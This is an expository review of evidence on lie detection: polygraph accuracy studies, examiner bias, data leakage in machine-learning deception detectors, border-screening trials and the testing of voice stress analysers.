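The 2011 survey by Gougler and colleagues was meant to help members of the American Polygraph Association choose techniques that met its new accuracy standards. It covered 38 studies and 3,723 examinations. For CQTs about a single incident, 89% of the decisions were right, excluding the 11% of tests that were inconclusive. Out of every 100 tests, about 79 gave the right answer, 10 gave the wrong one and 11 gave none.

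Gougler and colleagues acknowledge that relying on confessions may have inflated the results in their survey. One study they included used only cases confirmed by confession and reported 100% accuracy. It tested one of two techniques with an average accuracy of 99.4%, which the survey left out of its main averages partly because the developers had run the studies and taken part in them. Matte, who developed that technique, objects that the survey should have credited its extra questions about the fear of a mistaken result. Those questions may help, but this study is poor evidence that they do, because selecting cases by confession could have pushed its accuracy to 100%.

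The largest review, by Honts and colleagues, covers 138 sets of results, 59 of which appeared after the National Research Council had finished collecting studies. The reviewers included weak studies to test whether the kind of study affected the result.

Their main measure, the detection efficiency coefficient, is the correlation between the truth and the verdict. Innocent people count as +1 and guilty people as −1. A verdict of "truthful" counts as +1, "inconclusive" as 0 and "deceptive" as −1. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and an inconclusive result lowers it by less than a mistake does. The average was 0.69, and individual results ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. In a study with equal numbers of guilty and innocent people and no inconclusive results, a test that was right about 85% of the time in both groups would score roughly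 0.69, so the average does not mean that 69% of verdicts were correct.

Honts and colleagues found no publication bias. If researchers had left disappointing small studies unpublished, the published ones would tend to show higher accuracy than the large studies, and they did not. This check would not reveal a bias that affected large and small studies equally, as choosing cases by confession could. Honts and Handler, two of the three authors, are licensed polygraph examiners and work as expert witnesses. Handler also works for Converus, a lie-detection company, and edits the American Polygraph Association's journal.

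### Why the error rate is still in dispute

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reach a very different conclusion in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018). They argue that research has improved little since the National Research Council's report, that CQT supporters have misrepresented the report as backing claims of 90% accuracy or better, and that the test's error rate is still unknown. Honts and colleagues wrote partly in reply.

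The two sides disagree first about whether laboratory results apply to real suspects. Honts and colleagues found an average coefficient of 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. They conclude that experiments slightly underestimate the test's accuracy, because people with more at stake react more strongly to the question that threatens them. But confession selection would also raise the coefficients in field studies. Experiments can help separate the two explanations because researchers know for certain who lied. In the experiments, the average was 0.61 when participants had no explicit incentive to pass and 0.66 when they had one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Motivation may improve accuracy a little, but most of the evidence that it does comes from comparing experiments with field studies, which also differ in how researchers decided who was guilty.

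Honts and colleagues also ask whether 42 peer-reviewed field studies could plausibly all be misleading. None had as many false positives as true positives, and independent errors would be unlikely to point the same way 42 times. But nearly all the studies used confessions, so they could share the same flaw. Honts and colleagues themselves call the studies' methods "disturbingly invariant".

Two field studies did not depend on confessions. In 2013 Avital Ginton, a polygraph researcher, published a method for cases in which two people give contradictory accounts and both take the test. For example, one says the other hit him, and the other denies it. If exactly one of them is lying, researchers can work out the error rates from the pattern of results without knowing who lied.

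Suppose that in 100 such pairs both people fail in 16, both pass in 5, and one passes and one fails in 79. If both fail, the test has wrongly flagged a truthful person, and if both pass, it has missed a liar. If the two results in a pair are independent, then *s*(1 − *c*) = 0.16 and (1 − *s*)*c* = 0.05, where *s* is the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Solving these gives a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 83%. The equations also fit a test that is nearly always wrong, which the researcher has to rule out. These invented numbers give almost the same answer as Ginton's real cases, where the estimates were 94% and 83.5% after leaving out the 20% that were inconclusive.

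The method avoids the confession problem, but it works only if the two tests are independent. If an examiner flipped a coin to decide the first person's result and then gave the second person the opposite one, reasonably assuming that only one of them was lying, all 100 pairs would contain one pass and one fail, and the equations would give perfect accuracy. Each person would therefore need a different examiner who did not know the other result.

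Honts and colleagues report coefficients of 0.80 for Ginton's study and 0.72 for a 2014 study of the same type by Mao and colleagues, compared with a mean of 0.71 for field studies. They argue that the paired studies should have given lower figures if confessions had greatly inflated those from the other field studies. The argument is fair, but it depends on two studies, and the critics reject Ginton's. Ginton (2020) replied to them in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*, and Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) answered in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* that the estimates "cannot be trusted".

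### Keep the examiner from knowing the case

Even when researchers know for certain who lied, they can credit body signals with accuracy that came from other information. Suppose the case file points to the right suspect 80% of the time, and the examiner reads it before the test. If the examiner's questions and scoring follow the file, the polygraph will appear 80% accurate even if the body signals add nothing. The examiner should therefore be blind, meaning unaware of the evidence and of who is likely to be guilty.

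Several experiments show that expectations affect scoring. In 1994 Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar gave ten Israeli police examiners 14 sets of charts and told them, truthfully or not, that each person had either confessed or been cleared by someone else's confession. The examiners' scores moved towards what they had heard when the charts were ambiguous. When the charts were clear, the shift was not statistically significant. In a 2009 experiment, 82 examiners scored a truthful person's chart twice without being told it was the same chart. One examiner called it deceptive the first time. Nine did the second time, after the instructor falsely told them that a fingerprint from the crime scene was a 90% match.

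Krapohl and Dutton report a larger experiment in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2018). They sent the same 15 sets of charts to 102 examiners, and 73 returned scores. They told about half of the examiners that everyone tested had been truthful, and told the rest that everyone had been deceptive.

| Original verdict on the charts | Examiners who expected truth | Examiners who expected deception |
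|---|---|---|
| Truthful (5 cases) | 91% called truthful | 51% called truthful |
| Deceptive (5 cases) | 67% called deceptive | 91% called deceptive |
| Inconclusive (5 cases) | 43% called truthful, 13% deceptive | 12% called truthful, 47% deceptive |

Unlike the Israeli experiment, this one found a large effect even for clear charts. Examiners with decades of experience were no less biased than beginners. But about half of the examiners never gave a verdict opposite to the original one. When a clear chart contradicted their expectations, they more often called it inconclusive. The examiners also worked without the independent review that many agencies require, which might catch some of these errors in practice. Nobody knew whether the people in the 15 cases had really lied, so the experiment measured bias rather than accuracy.

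A scoring program agreed with the original verdict on all ten clear cases, and a story about a fingerprint can't affect its scores. But software and blind scorers both work from recordings that the first examiner may already have influenced, so the person who asks the questions has to be blind too. One examiner could read the file and write the questions, and another could give the test.

Software that learns from examiners' verdicts can also reproduce their biases and mistakes. In 2023 Asonov and colleagues described a "second-opinion tool" trained on 2,094 recordings from real polygraph screenings, with the examiners' conclusions as labels. When critics objected, the team replied that it had found and corrected 30 problematic conclusions. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024), in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, answer that a reviewer's conclusion is also an opinion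 and does not establish who lied. The tool might still help an agency find charts that deserve another look, but a disagreement between it and the examiner would not show which was right.

### How accurate is a test about one known incident?

When examiners can ask about a specific act, the CQT gives some information about whether an untrained person is lying. The best evidence comes from experiments, because the researchers knew who had lied. Their average coefficient of 0.64 corresponds to being right about 82% of the time, assuming equal numbers of guilty and innocent people and no inconclusive results.

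No figure for real suspects is equally trustworthy, and the uncertainty is greatest for innocent people. Ginton estimates that the test wrongly flags about one in six innocent people who get a definite result. In the Canadian study, it failed to give the right answer for more than two in five innocent people. An investigator might still use a result to decide whom to interview first, but a court would need to know much more precisely how often innocent people fail. *Lie Detection*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, concludes that physiological methods detect lies better than people do by watching behaviour, but that detection rates are still well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

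Even a reliable accuracy figure for police tests would not apply to the tests that defence lawyers arrange privately and disclose only if the client passes. A guilty client has much less to fear from such a test and so may react less to the accusation. In 2001 Iacono knew of no study of how accurate these tests are.

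## Test the trained system on new people and in new settings

A machine-learning program fits its own scoring rule to labelled examples, and its developers often can't tell what the rule responds to. Even when the labels are accurate, it may be something other than lying. To find out, the developers have to test the program on people, places and equipment not used in its training.

### How a program learns to score a lie

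Developers reduce each labelled recording to a list of numbers, called features, such as average pupil size or the number of blinks. They then train a classifier by finding a combination of features that separates the lies from the truths. The trained classifier can turn the features of any new recording into a score.

A classifier usually does well on the recordings it learned from because it can adapt to their accidental quirks, so developers keep some recordings back for testing. If they have few recordings in total, they often use cross-validation. For example, they divide the recordings into ten parts, train the classifier on nine and test it on the tenth, then start again with a different part held back until they have used every part for testing.

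Testing on a held-out part of the data works only if the training parts contain no clues about the answers in the test part. Researchers call the presence of such clues data leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 fields. Leakage often goes unnoticed because its main symptom is an unusually good result.

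### How clues get into the test

Suppose Anna lies in an interview and Ben tells the truth. The researchers cut each interview into 20 clips, shuffle all 40 and hold back four for testing. The program then trains on about 18 clips of Anna, all labelled "lie". If it can recognise Anna's voice, it will label her remaining clips "lie" and be right every time, without learning anything about lying. The risk is high with EEG because brain waves differ so much between people that a program can memorise who someone is, as *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) explains.

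*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes an invented example with 30 people and 20 short EEG recordings of each. The classifier is right 97% of the time when the recordings are split randomly between the training and test sets, but only 71% of the time when all of a person's recordings go into the same set. These percentages are illustrative, but real data can produce an even larger gap.

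*Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* (Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues, 2026) used data from 27 people who wore a five-electrode headset, once while telling the truth and once while lying. A program trained on other recordings of the same group of people classified 99.94% of short test clips correctly. When the researchers tested a second program only on people absent from its training data, it classified 36 of 54 recordings correctly (66.7%), with an AUC of 0.58. The 66.7% is slightly generous because they chose the threshold using the same 54 scores. The two programs had different designs, but the researchers also tested each design both ways and saw a similar drop.

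The 99.94% figure covers 1,734 clips, but they overlapped heavily and came from only six recordings. It is also unclear what the program learned. Each person made one truthful and one deceptive recording, and the researchers never split a recording between training and testing, so a program that only recognized people would tend to mislabel their second recording. Nicolescu and colleagues call the figure an optimistic upper bound and treat the result for new people as the one that matters.

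Choosing features can leak answers too. Suppose a study has ten people and 1,000 features that have nothing to do with lying, each high or low at random. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being high for every liar and low for everyone else, so on average about one of the 1,000 will match perfectly. If the researchers pick that feature before cross-validating, it will classify all ten people correctly but do no better than a coin flip on an eleventh. Another example by Baygin and colleagues has 60 imaginary people and 10,000 random features, as many as the Johns Hopkins group extracted from polygraph signals. Choosing the features using everyone's labels gives an accuracy of 93%, while choosing them again within each training part gives 52%, which is close to chance.

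Developers can also get misleading results by reusing a test. Suppose they try 50 programs on the same 200 cases, and each program would be right 86% of the time in the long run. Some will score higher by luck, and the best of the 50 will score about 91% on average if their errors are independent. The developers need new cases to find out that this program is no better than the others.

Training and testing on different people doesn't help if the label is correlated with something else in the recording. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that look for lies in text. About a quarter of the reports used datasets in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on another website. A program could do well on these datasets by learning how the two groups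 write. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) suggests that text classifiers often succeed by using patterns like these rather than by identifying an intent to deceive.

Video has the same problem. A widely used dataset of real trials contains 121 clips of 56 speakers, which its makers labelled using verdicts and exonerations. According to *SVC 2026*, the clips include courtroom testimony, statements from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and defendants' statements on television crime programmes. If 45 of 50 "lies" in such a dataset came from a courtroom camera and 40 of 50 "truths" from a television studio, a program that recognised only the courtroom would be right about 85 of the 100 clips, including clips of people it had never processed before. It would also label every truthful statement made in court as a lie.

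### A polygraph scorer that made no mistakes

Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, trained a neural network to score polygraph charts in South Korea. Volunteers cleaned an office desk, and some of them stole a ring from a drawer. All the volunteers then denied the theft in a comparison question test. The researchers discarded 13 recordings because of movement. The network classified 77 of the remaining 78 correctly and one as inconclusive.

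Each of the 78 recordings contained nine question sets with the same label, making 702 sets in all. Heo and Hwang say they divided the sets into ten parts, but they don't mention keeping each person's sets together. If they divided the sets at random, then each time the network scored a set, its training data included, on average, about seven of the same person's other eight sets. The network may therefore have recognised people by their pulse and breathing. Rerunning the analysis with each person's sets kept together would take little work, and the researchers offer the data on request.

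They also ran two older scoring programs, PolyScore and OSS-3, on the 78 cases. The comparison shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on how inconclusive results are handled.

| Program | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Accuracy without inconclusive results | Share of all 78 cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyScore | 32 | 11 | 35 | 74% | 41% |
| OSS-3 | 52 | 25 | 1 | 68% | 67% |
| New network | 77 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 99% |

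PolyScore looks better than OSS-3 if inconclusive cases are left out and much worse if they are counted. Both ways of counting are valid, since an agency may prefer a program that gives no answer to one that guesses. But a buyer needs the numbers of correct, wrong and inconclusive results, given separately for liars and truthful people.

The comparison with the new network was also unfair. The older programs had to apply existing scoring rules to new people in a new experiment, while the network had trained on recordings from that same experiment. The network might still be better, but a fair comparison would use a third group of people whose data had not been used to build any of the programs.

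### Eye tracking against the polygraph in Krakow

*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) avoided the most obvious leaks. The researchers recruited 39 people, mostly students and staff of the AGH University of Krakow, and each person picked one of two sealed envelopes. Twenty found instructions to take a key from a lecturer's jacket, enter the lecturer's office and copy exam questions from a laptop. The other 19 waited. Everyone then took two concealed information tests about the theft, one with a polygraph and one with an eye tracker.

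The eye-tracking test had seven questions, each asked three times. After each question, four pictures appeared together for 7.5 seconds, one of which showed the true detail, such as the black bag in which the thief had left the questions. The researchers calculated 19 features from pupil size and from how long and how often a person looked at the true detail compared with the other pictures. Guilty people tended to look longer at the true detail, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

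The best classifier correctly classified 37 of the 39 people (94.9%), including all 19 innocent people and 18 of the 20 guilty ones. The polygraph correctly classified 30 of the 34 people (88.2%) who remained after the researchers excluded five.

Thirty-nine people are too few to measure the system's accuracy precisely. With 37 of the 39 classified correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. A system that is right 83% of the time in the long run would still get 37 or more right in about 3% of such tests. The interval for the polygraph runs from about 73% to 95%, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two methods.

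The interval allows for chance in who took part, but not for the choice of classifier. Celniak and colleagues tested on two people at a time, after choosing the features and training the classifier on everyone else, so the test pair's recordings influenced neither step. But they tried three types of classifier with many settings and reported the best result, and they describe no final test on people whose data played no part in that choice. The other two types were right only 64% and 74% of the time, and wrongly flagged at least half of the innocent people. Some classifiers suit small datasets better than others, but more than one type should usually be able to detect a strong signal. The gap therefore makes it likely that the 94.9% is partly due to chance, because the best of many results tends to be a lucky one.

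The polygraph's 88.2% excludes five participants. The paper variously attributes their exclusion to signs that participants were trying to influence the recording, to poor data and to an examiner who could not reach a conclusion. An agency would still have had to decide how to handle these five people. If they count as not correct, the polygraph was right about 30 of 39 people (77%). This makes the eye tracker look better by comparison, since it produced a verdict for everyone.

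In other ways, the comparison put the polygraph at a disadvantage. The polygraph test had only four questions, and the examiner scored only skin conductance, using a fixed rule, while the researchers could fit the eye tracker's rule to this group of people. The polygraph's threshold for recognition was also low, at 5 out of 8. A person who knows nothing would score at least 5 in 63 of the 625 equally likely results, or about 10% of the time. At that rate, chance would produce one or two false positives among the 17 remaining innocent people, and the polygraph flagged two.

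The study tested the classifier on new people, but always with the same theft, room and pictures. A real investigation would need new pictures for every crime. When the researchers left out the pictures of simple objects such as the key and the gloves, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 87.2%, which suggests that the choice of pictures matters. The researchers have published the raw eye-tracking data, so others can check the analysis. The next step would be to test the classifier, unchanged, on a different mock crime.

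### From one dataset to another

Researchers have begun to test programs meant to detect lies from faces and voices on datasets the programs weren't trained on. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a program on video and sound and tested it in two ways. For the easier test, they trained it on other clips from the test dataset, and for the harder one, they trained it only on two other datasets.

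| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS (game show) | 73.2% | 63.5% | 9.8 |
| Bag-of-Lies (laboratory) | 63.5% | 59.6% | 3.8 |
| MU3D (laboratory) | 61.3% | 57.2% | 4.0 |
| Average | 66.0% | 60.1% | 5.9 |

Guessing is right about half the time on these datasets, so the six-point drop cut the program's average lead over guessing from 16 points to 10.

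Progress on this harder test has been slow. In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached an average of 58.6% at best when they trained on one dataset and tested on another, and 59.7% when they used several training datasets and a method designed for the purpose. The organisers of a competition, *SVC 2025* (2025), called general performance across datasets unsatisfactory. In their 2026 competition, the winners among 18 teams in the deception task reached 71.4% by turning measurements of the face into written descriptions and having a large language model analyse them. That is clearly better than earlier results, though it comes from one competition.

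The teams in second and third place reached 57.6% and 57.2% accuracy, and even these figures overstate how well their programs worked. *SVC 2026* also reports an F1 score, which is high only if a program both catches most liars and is usually right when it flags someone. The winners scored 64 out of 100, and the other two teams scored 8 and 11. A program with 57.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 8 probably put nearly every clip in the same category.

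Loconte and colleagues found that programs for detecting written lies were also less accurate on new datasets, scoring 4.7 points lower on average than when researchers cross-validated them within one dataset. Researchers had tested only 24% of the 6,136 programs in the review on a different dataset. Some programs that could recognise deceptive opinions did no better than chance with deceptive intentions.

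Accuracy does not always fall to near chance on new people, however. In *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025) report that a neural network recognised concealed knowledge from EEG with 86.7% accuracy in what they describe as a test across people. This was the best result from several methods, so it may be somewhat high. A concealed information test also provides a well-understood response for the program to detect, which an unscripted conversation does not.

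Developers should report the result for each new setting, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. In one example by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier is right 93% of the time when data from three hospitals are mixed. When it is tested on each hospital after training on the other two, its accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61%. The average of 77% greatly overstates its accuracy at the third hospital.

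### Lie detection at the border

Governments have used deception screening, or tried it on travellers, with much less evidence than this. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration began training airport staff to look for 94 signs of bad intent, including fleeting facial expressions. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the programme began without any scientific validation, had cost $900 million by 2013 and led to racial profiling.

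The European Union then spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and gave a similar task to software. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam while a program scored small movements of their faces for signs of deception. In the developers' published pilot, about 30 volunteers played honest or dishonest travellers and answered questions about a suitcase. The reported accuracy was about 75%, but in a group that small, 23 correct results out of 30 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The volunteers were also acting, so the pilot could not show how often the program would flag a tired, honest traveller at a real border.

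The project held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In 2019, a reporter for The Intercept tried the system and answered 16 questions honestly, but it classified four of the answers as false. Estimating the system's error rate would have required counting such mistakes across a larger group of people.

Outsiders could not easily check iBorderCtrl's own evaluation. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for documents it had withheld partly to protect the developers' commercial interests. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour but let the agency withhold information about the technology itself. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023. The project never became a working border system. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes polygraphs and similar tools for border control as high-risk rather than banning them,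 and sets requirements for their testing and documentation.

### Does a score mean the same for everyone?

A program can do well on average and still do badly on one group of people. Suppose it correctly clears 95% of 900 truthful people without an anxiety disorder, but only 45% of 100 truthful people with one. It clears 900 of the 1,000 overall, so its specificity is 90%. The developer could report that figure without mentioning that the program failed to clear more than half of the people with an anxiety disorder.

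Small studies can't rule this out. The Krakow eye tracker wrongly flagged none of 19 innocent people, but a test that wrongly flags 15% of innocent people would also flag none of 19 about 5% of the time. Nineteen people are too few to estimate the overall rate of false alarms, let alone the rate for each group. Laboratory volunteers are also often alike. Everyone in the Korean polygraph experiment was between 19 and 27, and pupils, skin and blood vessels change with age.

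There are good reasons to suspect differences between groups, although few studies of deception software have measured them. The research on stigma and blood pressure suggests that people who expect to be disbelieved, because of past treatment or a stereotype about their group, may react more strongly to an accusation. An experimenter could test this by telling a random half of the truthful participants that the examiner already doubts them, then comparing how many in each half fail.

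Medication and disability can change the signal regardless of what a person feels. Some common medicines alter heart rate, sweating or pupil size. An eye tracker may misread someone whose eyes move involuntarily, and software that scores faces may misread someone with facial paralysis. People also differ in how comfortable they are looking at a face or a screen. Celniak and colleagues say future studies should examine eye conditions and psychological differences, among other things. Leaving such people out of a study makes the results tidier, but the agency that buys the system will still encounter them.

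Skin tone is a particular problem for cameras that read the pulse, because they measure tiny changes in colour as blood flows through the face, and darker skin reflects less of the light that carries this signal. *SVC 2026* lists skin tone, lighting, camera type and movement among the differences that make most methods much less accurate. Developers can test the effect of skin tone without asking anyone to lie, by comparing the camera's pulse readings with a chest sensor's on people with a wide range of skin tones.

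The evidence on whether a system trained in one country works in another is weak. Huang and colleagues collected clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of a television game in which three people claim the same identity and two of them are lying. Their program's accuracy averaged 62.6% when it trained and tested on the same country, and 57.7% when it trained on one country and tested on another. But two-thirds of the clips were lies, so calling everyone a liar would be right 67% of the time, more often than the program was for any pair of countries. With results that weak, the five-point gap is little evidence of whether people in different countries lie differently. The shows also differed in language and production, and only 51 clips were Bulgarian.

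A larger study could set one threshold for everyone and report sensitivity and specificity for each group. If the false alarm rates differed, the developer could try a separate threshold for each group. That would require reliable information about each person's group, and it would treat two people with the same score differently, which may be unlawful or unacceptable. Separate thresholds also wouldn't help in a group where the scores of liars and truthful people overlap almost completely.

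### People who try to change the result

Examinees can try to alter their responses, and people with more to hide have more reason to prepare. In some experiments, tests based on brain scans and brain waves lost most of their accuracy when participants tried to alter their responses. A validation study therefore has to include people who try to evade the test, and it has to report their results separately, because an average over mostly cooperative volunteers would obscure any loss of accuracy.

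Celniak and colleagues call resistance to attempts to influence the result a crucial advantage of eye tracking, because people have less conscious control over their gaze. Their experiment gives little support for this. They asked guilty participants to hide what they knew but gave them no training or particular strategy, and they say later studies should test people who have had instructions. Researchers could prepare a random half of the guilty participants in this way, along with some of the innocent ones, because truthful people who fear a mistake may also try to influence the result. They would have to decide beforehand how to score anyone they catch trying. In Krakow, the polygraph examiner noticed signs of such attempts in both guilty and innocent participants, so treating an attempt as proof of guilt would have misclassified some innocent people.

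## Have independent teams repeat the result

A lie detector may succeed in one study, even on new people, because of luck or a mistake that nobody noticed. A different team that repeats the study is unlikely to have the same luck and, if it works independently, is less likely to make the same mistake.

### How much a second success adds

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 bodily signals of lying, and 100 of them are real. Suppose also that a study detects a real signal half the time and wrongly reports a useless one 5% of the time. If researchers study each signal once, they will get 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so only about 53% of the positive results (50 out of 95) will be correct.

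Suppose a second team tests the 95 successful signals on new people. About 25 of the 50 real signals succeed again, but only about two of the 45 useless ones do. A signal with two independent successes therefore has a 92% chance of being real. Each success multiplies the odds that a signal is real by ten (0.50 divided by 0.05), so the odds rise from 1 to 9 before testing, to 10 to 9 after one success, and 100 to 9 after two. A signal that succeeds once and then fails still has a 37% chance of being real, so one failed repetition does not refute a claim.

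The jump to 92% depends on the second study being independent. If both teams filmed the liars in a brighter room than the truthful people, a useless pupil measure could appear to detect lies in both studies because of the lighting.

| Chance that a useless signal succeeds again | Chance that a signal with two successes is real |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent studies) | 92% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 53% |

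In the bottom row, a useless signal is as likely to pass the second study as a real one, so the second study adds no evidence. The same is true if a team reruns its own program on its own recordings, because every signal that passed before will pass again.

Unpublished failures also weaken the evidence. In ten independent studies, a useless signal has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least twice. If a company ran ten studies and published only two successes, a reader who knew the total but not the other eight results should put the chance that the signal is real at about 56%, not 92%.

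### New analysis, new people, real use

Researchers can reanalyze the original recordings to find mistakes and arbitrary choices in the analysis, but this can't expose a flaw in how the original team made the recordings. They have to repeat the study with new participants to find out whether the result depended on the particular people who took part. A field test shows whether the method works on the people and in the conditions it is meant for, if the researchers can establish who lied.

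Even a new analysis of the same data can change the result a great deal. In 2001 the US Defense Department's polygraph institute and some outside researchers filmed army trainees with a heat-sensing camera after a mock crime. The outside researchers reported in *Nature* that the camera correctly classified 17 of 20 people and the polygraph only 14. The National Research Council points out that 25 participants were usable, and that the report did not explain how the researchers chose the 20 or what rule they used to classify someone as deceptive. In the institute's own analysis, the polygraph did better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.70 for the camera. Combining the two gave 0.92, but nobody had checked that figure on new people.

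### A tremor in the voice

Two voice-analysis products have had more independent testing than most lie detectors. The older one, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), went on sale in 1988. Its maker, a company called the National Institute for Truth Verification, said in 2006 that more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies used it. The program charts each spoken answer, and an examiner looks at the shape of the chart. A pointed peak is supposed to mean the answer is truthful, and a flattened one is supposed to mean stress and possibly a lie.

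Sellers of voice stress analysers often cite a 1971 article by the physiologist Olof Lippold to support the theory that stress alters a tremor of about 10 cycles a second in the vocal muscles. In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, the phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) reviewed the research and found that Lippold had studied muscles that move the body, such as those of the arms, legs and fingers, and never mentioned psychological stress. They found only one experiment, from 1981, that had looked for the tremor in the larynx. Electrodes in two of a young man's larynx muscles detected no such tremor, although the same method detected it in his biceps.

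One man is a very small sample, and the tremor might exist in the larynx at another frequency. But timing is also a problem, because one cycle of a tremor at 10 cycles a second lasts a tenth of a second. That is longer than most speech sounds, and the larynx muscles may readjust several times in that period. In 2002, Haddad and colleagues fed a similar device, the Diogenes Lantern, artificial tones with tremors of different speeds, and it hardly responded to the differences. It measured changes in the energy of the sound between 20 and 40 cycles a second, outside the range its makers advertised.

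Such a device could still detect stress by accident. Haddad and colleagues found that voice analysers could recognise stress, but did not find that they could distinguish the stress of lying from fear or anger.

### Thorns and plateaus

The Israeli company Nemesysco says its Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) detects traces of brain activity in speech and can distinguish deception from excitement, confusion and other kinds of stress. The company's training materials describe "8,000 mathematical algorithms" applied to "129 voice frequencies".

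Eriksson and Lacerda read the code that the inventor, Amir Liberman, had published in a patent. It was about 500 lines long and required little more than secondary-school mathematics. A digital recording is a list of numbers that give the height of the sound wave at successive instants. The program counts "thorns", which are numbers higher or lower than both neighbours, and "plateaus", which are short runs of nearly equal numbers. In the sequence 2, 6, 3, 3, 3, 7, for example, the 6 is a thorn and the three 3s are a plateau.

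The program first counts these features in a sample of the person's neutral speech, then looks for changes. It treats the average number of thorns as "emotional stress", the average number of plateaus as "cognitive stress" and the average length of a plateau as the level of "thinking". It also calculates a lie score. In the patent's example, a score below 50 suggests a lie, 50 to 60 sarcasm or humour, 60 to 130 the truth, 130 to 170 exaggeration and above 170 a lie.

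The patent gives no reason for these labels or ranges. Eriksson and Lacerda wrote their own version of the program and ran it on an interview with a Swedish politician, whom it rated as untruthful and under low stress. When they swapped the labels, it rated the politician as truthful and under high stress, which seemed just as believable. The counts also depend on how the recorder converts sound into numbers, so two recordings of the same sentence could give different results.

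This is strong evidence that the labels are arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that the counts are useless. A harsher or higher voice could well produce more thorns, and people under stress sometimes speak differently. Nemesysco might also have improved the program since the patent. Eriksson and Lacerda reply that the company still cited the patent, and that its technical letters to another research group matched the published code. Researchers who test the product itself don't need to settle whether the program has changed.

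### Urine tests in an Oklahoma jail

Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, tested both products on 319 men in the Oklahoma County jail who had been arrested within the previous 48 hours. In early 2006 they asked the men whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours. A urine test then showed who had lied, so the study avoided the problem with confessions that affects most polygraph field studies.

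The researchers had taken each company's training course and used question formats that both companies had approved. They scored the recordings themselves and also sent them to experts who trained users for the companies. None of the scorers knew the urine results.

On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of lies and cleared 92% of truthful answers. The researchers concluded that neither program did better than chance. Pooling the answers about all the drugs shows how much the results depended on who read the output.

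| Program and examiner | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA, researchers | 20% | 10% |
| CVSA, company's expert | 19% | 27% |
| LVA, researchers | 15% | 5% |
| LVA, company's experts | 4% | 7% |

The researchers flagged lies two or three times as often as truthful answers, which looks better than chance, but the truthful answers include admissions of drug use, which an examiner could clear without analysing the voice. The companies' experts, who should have been better at reading the output, flagged truthful answers more often than lies. The LVA experts caught 3 of 68 lies and still got 85% of all the answers right because most were true, but clearing everyone would have been right 91% of the time.

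The experts and the researchers also disagreed about individual answers. The correlation between their verdicts ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the program and the drug. The CVSA expert could not use about half of the charts because the microphone had overloaded.

The test had weaknesses. Some men may have forgotten smoking marijuana three weeks earlier. The researchers had promised the men that their answers would not be used against them, so the men had less to fear than suspects in a police interview. But some lied even though they knew a urine test would follow.

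The jail study also suggests why police officers may believe these products work. Of the men who tested positive for a drug, 14% denied all recent use, compared with 40% in a 2003 survey at the same jail without voice analysis. The interviews differed in other ways, but many of the men called the equipment a lie detector and may have been afraid to lie. An officer who gets more admissions this way will credit the software, even if its results are random. Believing that the equipment can detect lies can also lead an innocent person to confess.

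### The company's objections and a second team

V Worldwide, which distributed LVA in the United States, reviewed the jail protocol before the LVA interviews began. Its trainer wrote that the researchers had "done better than anyone" in setting it up and added, "It should work!" After the data were collected, the company's chief operating officer objected that the questions were asked too quickly, that answering in full sentences was unnatural and that the men faced no real consequences for lying. He recommended repeating the study.

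Some of these objections are reasonable, and Damphousse and colleagues agreed that further tests should take them into account. They also pointed out that they had wanted yes-or-no answers, but the company's trainers had insisted on full sentences. An objection that a company raises only after a bad result is hard to evaluate, because nobody knows whether the company would have raised it after a good one.

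Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009) at the University of Florida tested LVA differently in *Stress and Deception in Speech*. They recruited people with strong views on subjects such as religion or gun control and recorded them making statements that contradicted those views. The speakers believed that their peers would hear and see them. For some recordings, the researchers added the threat of electric shocks. They measured skin conductance, pulse and reported anxiety, and kept only the 48 speakers whose combined stress level had more than doubled.

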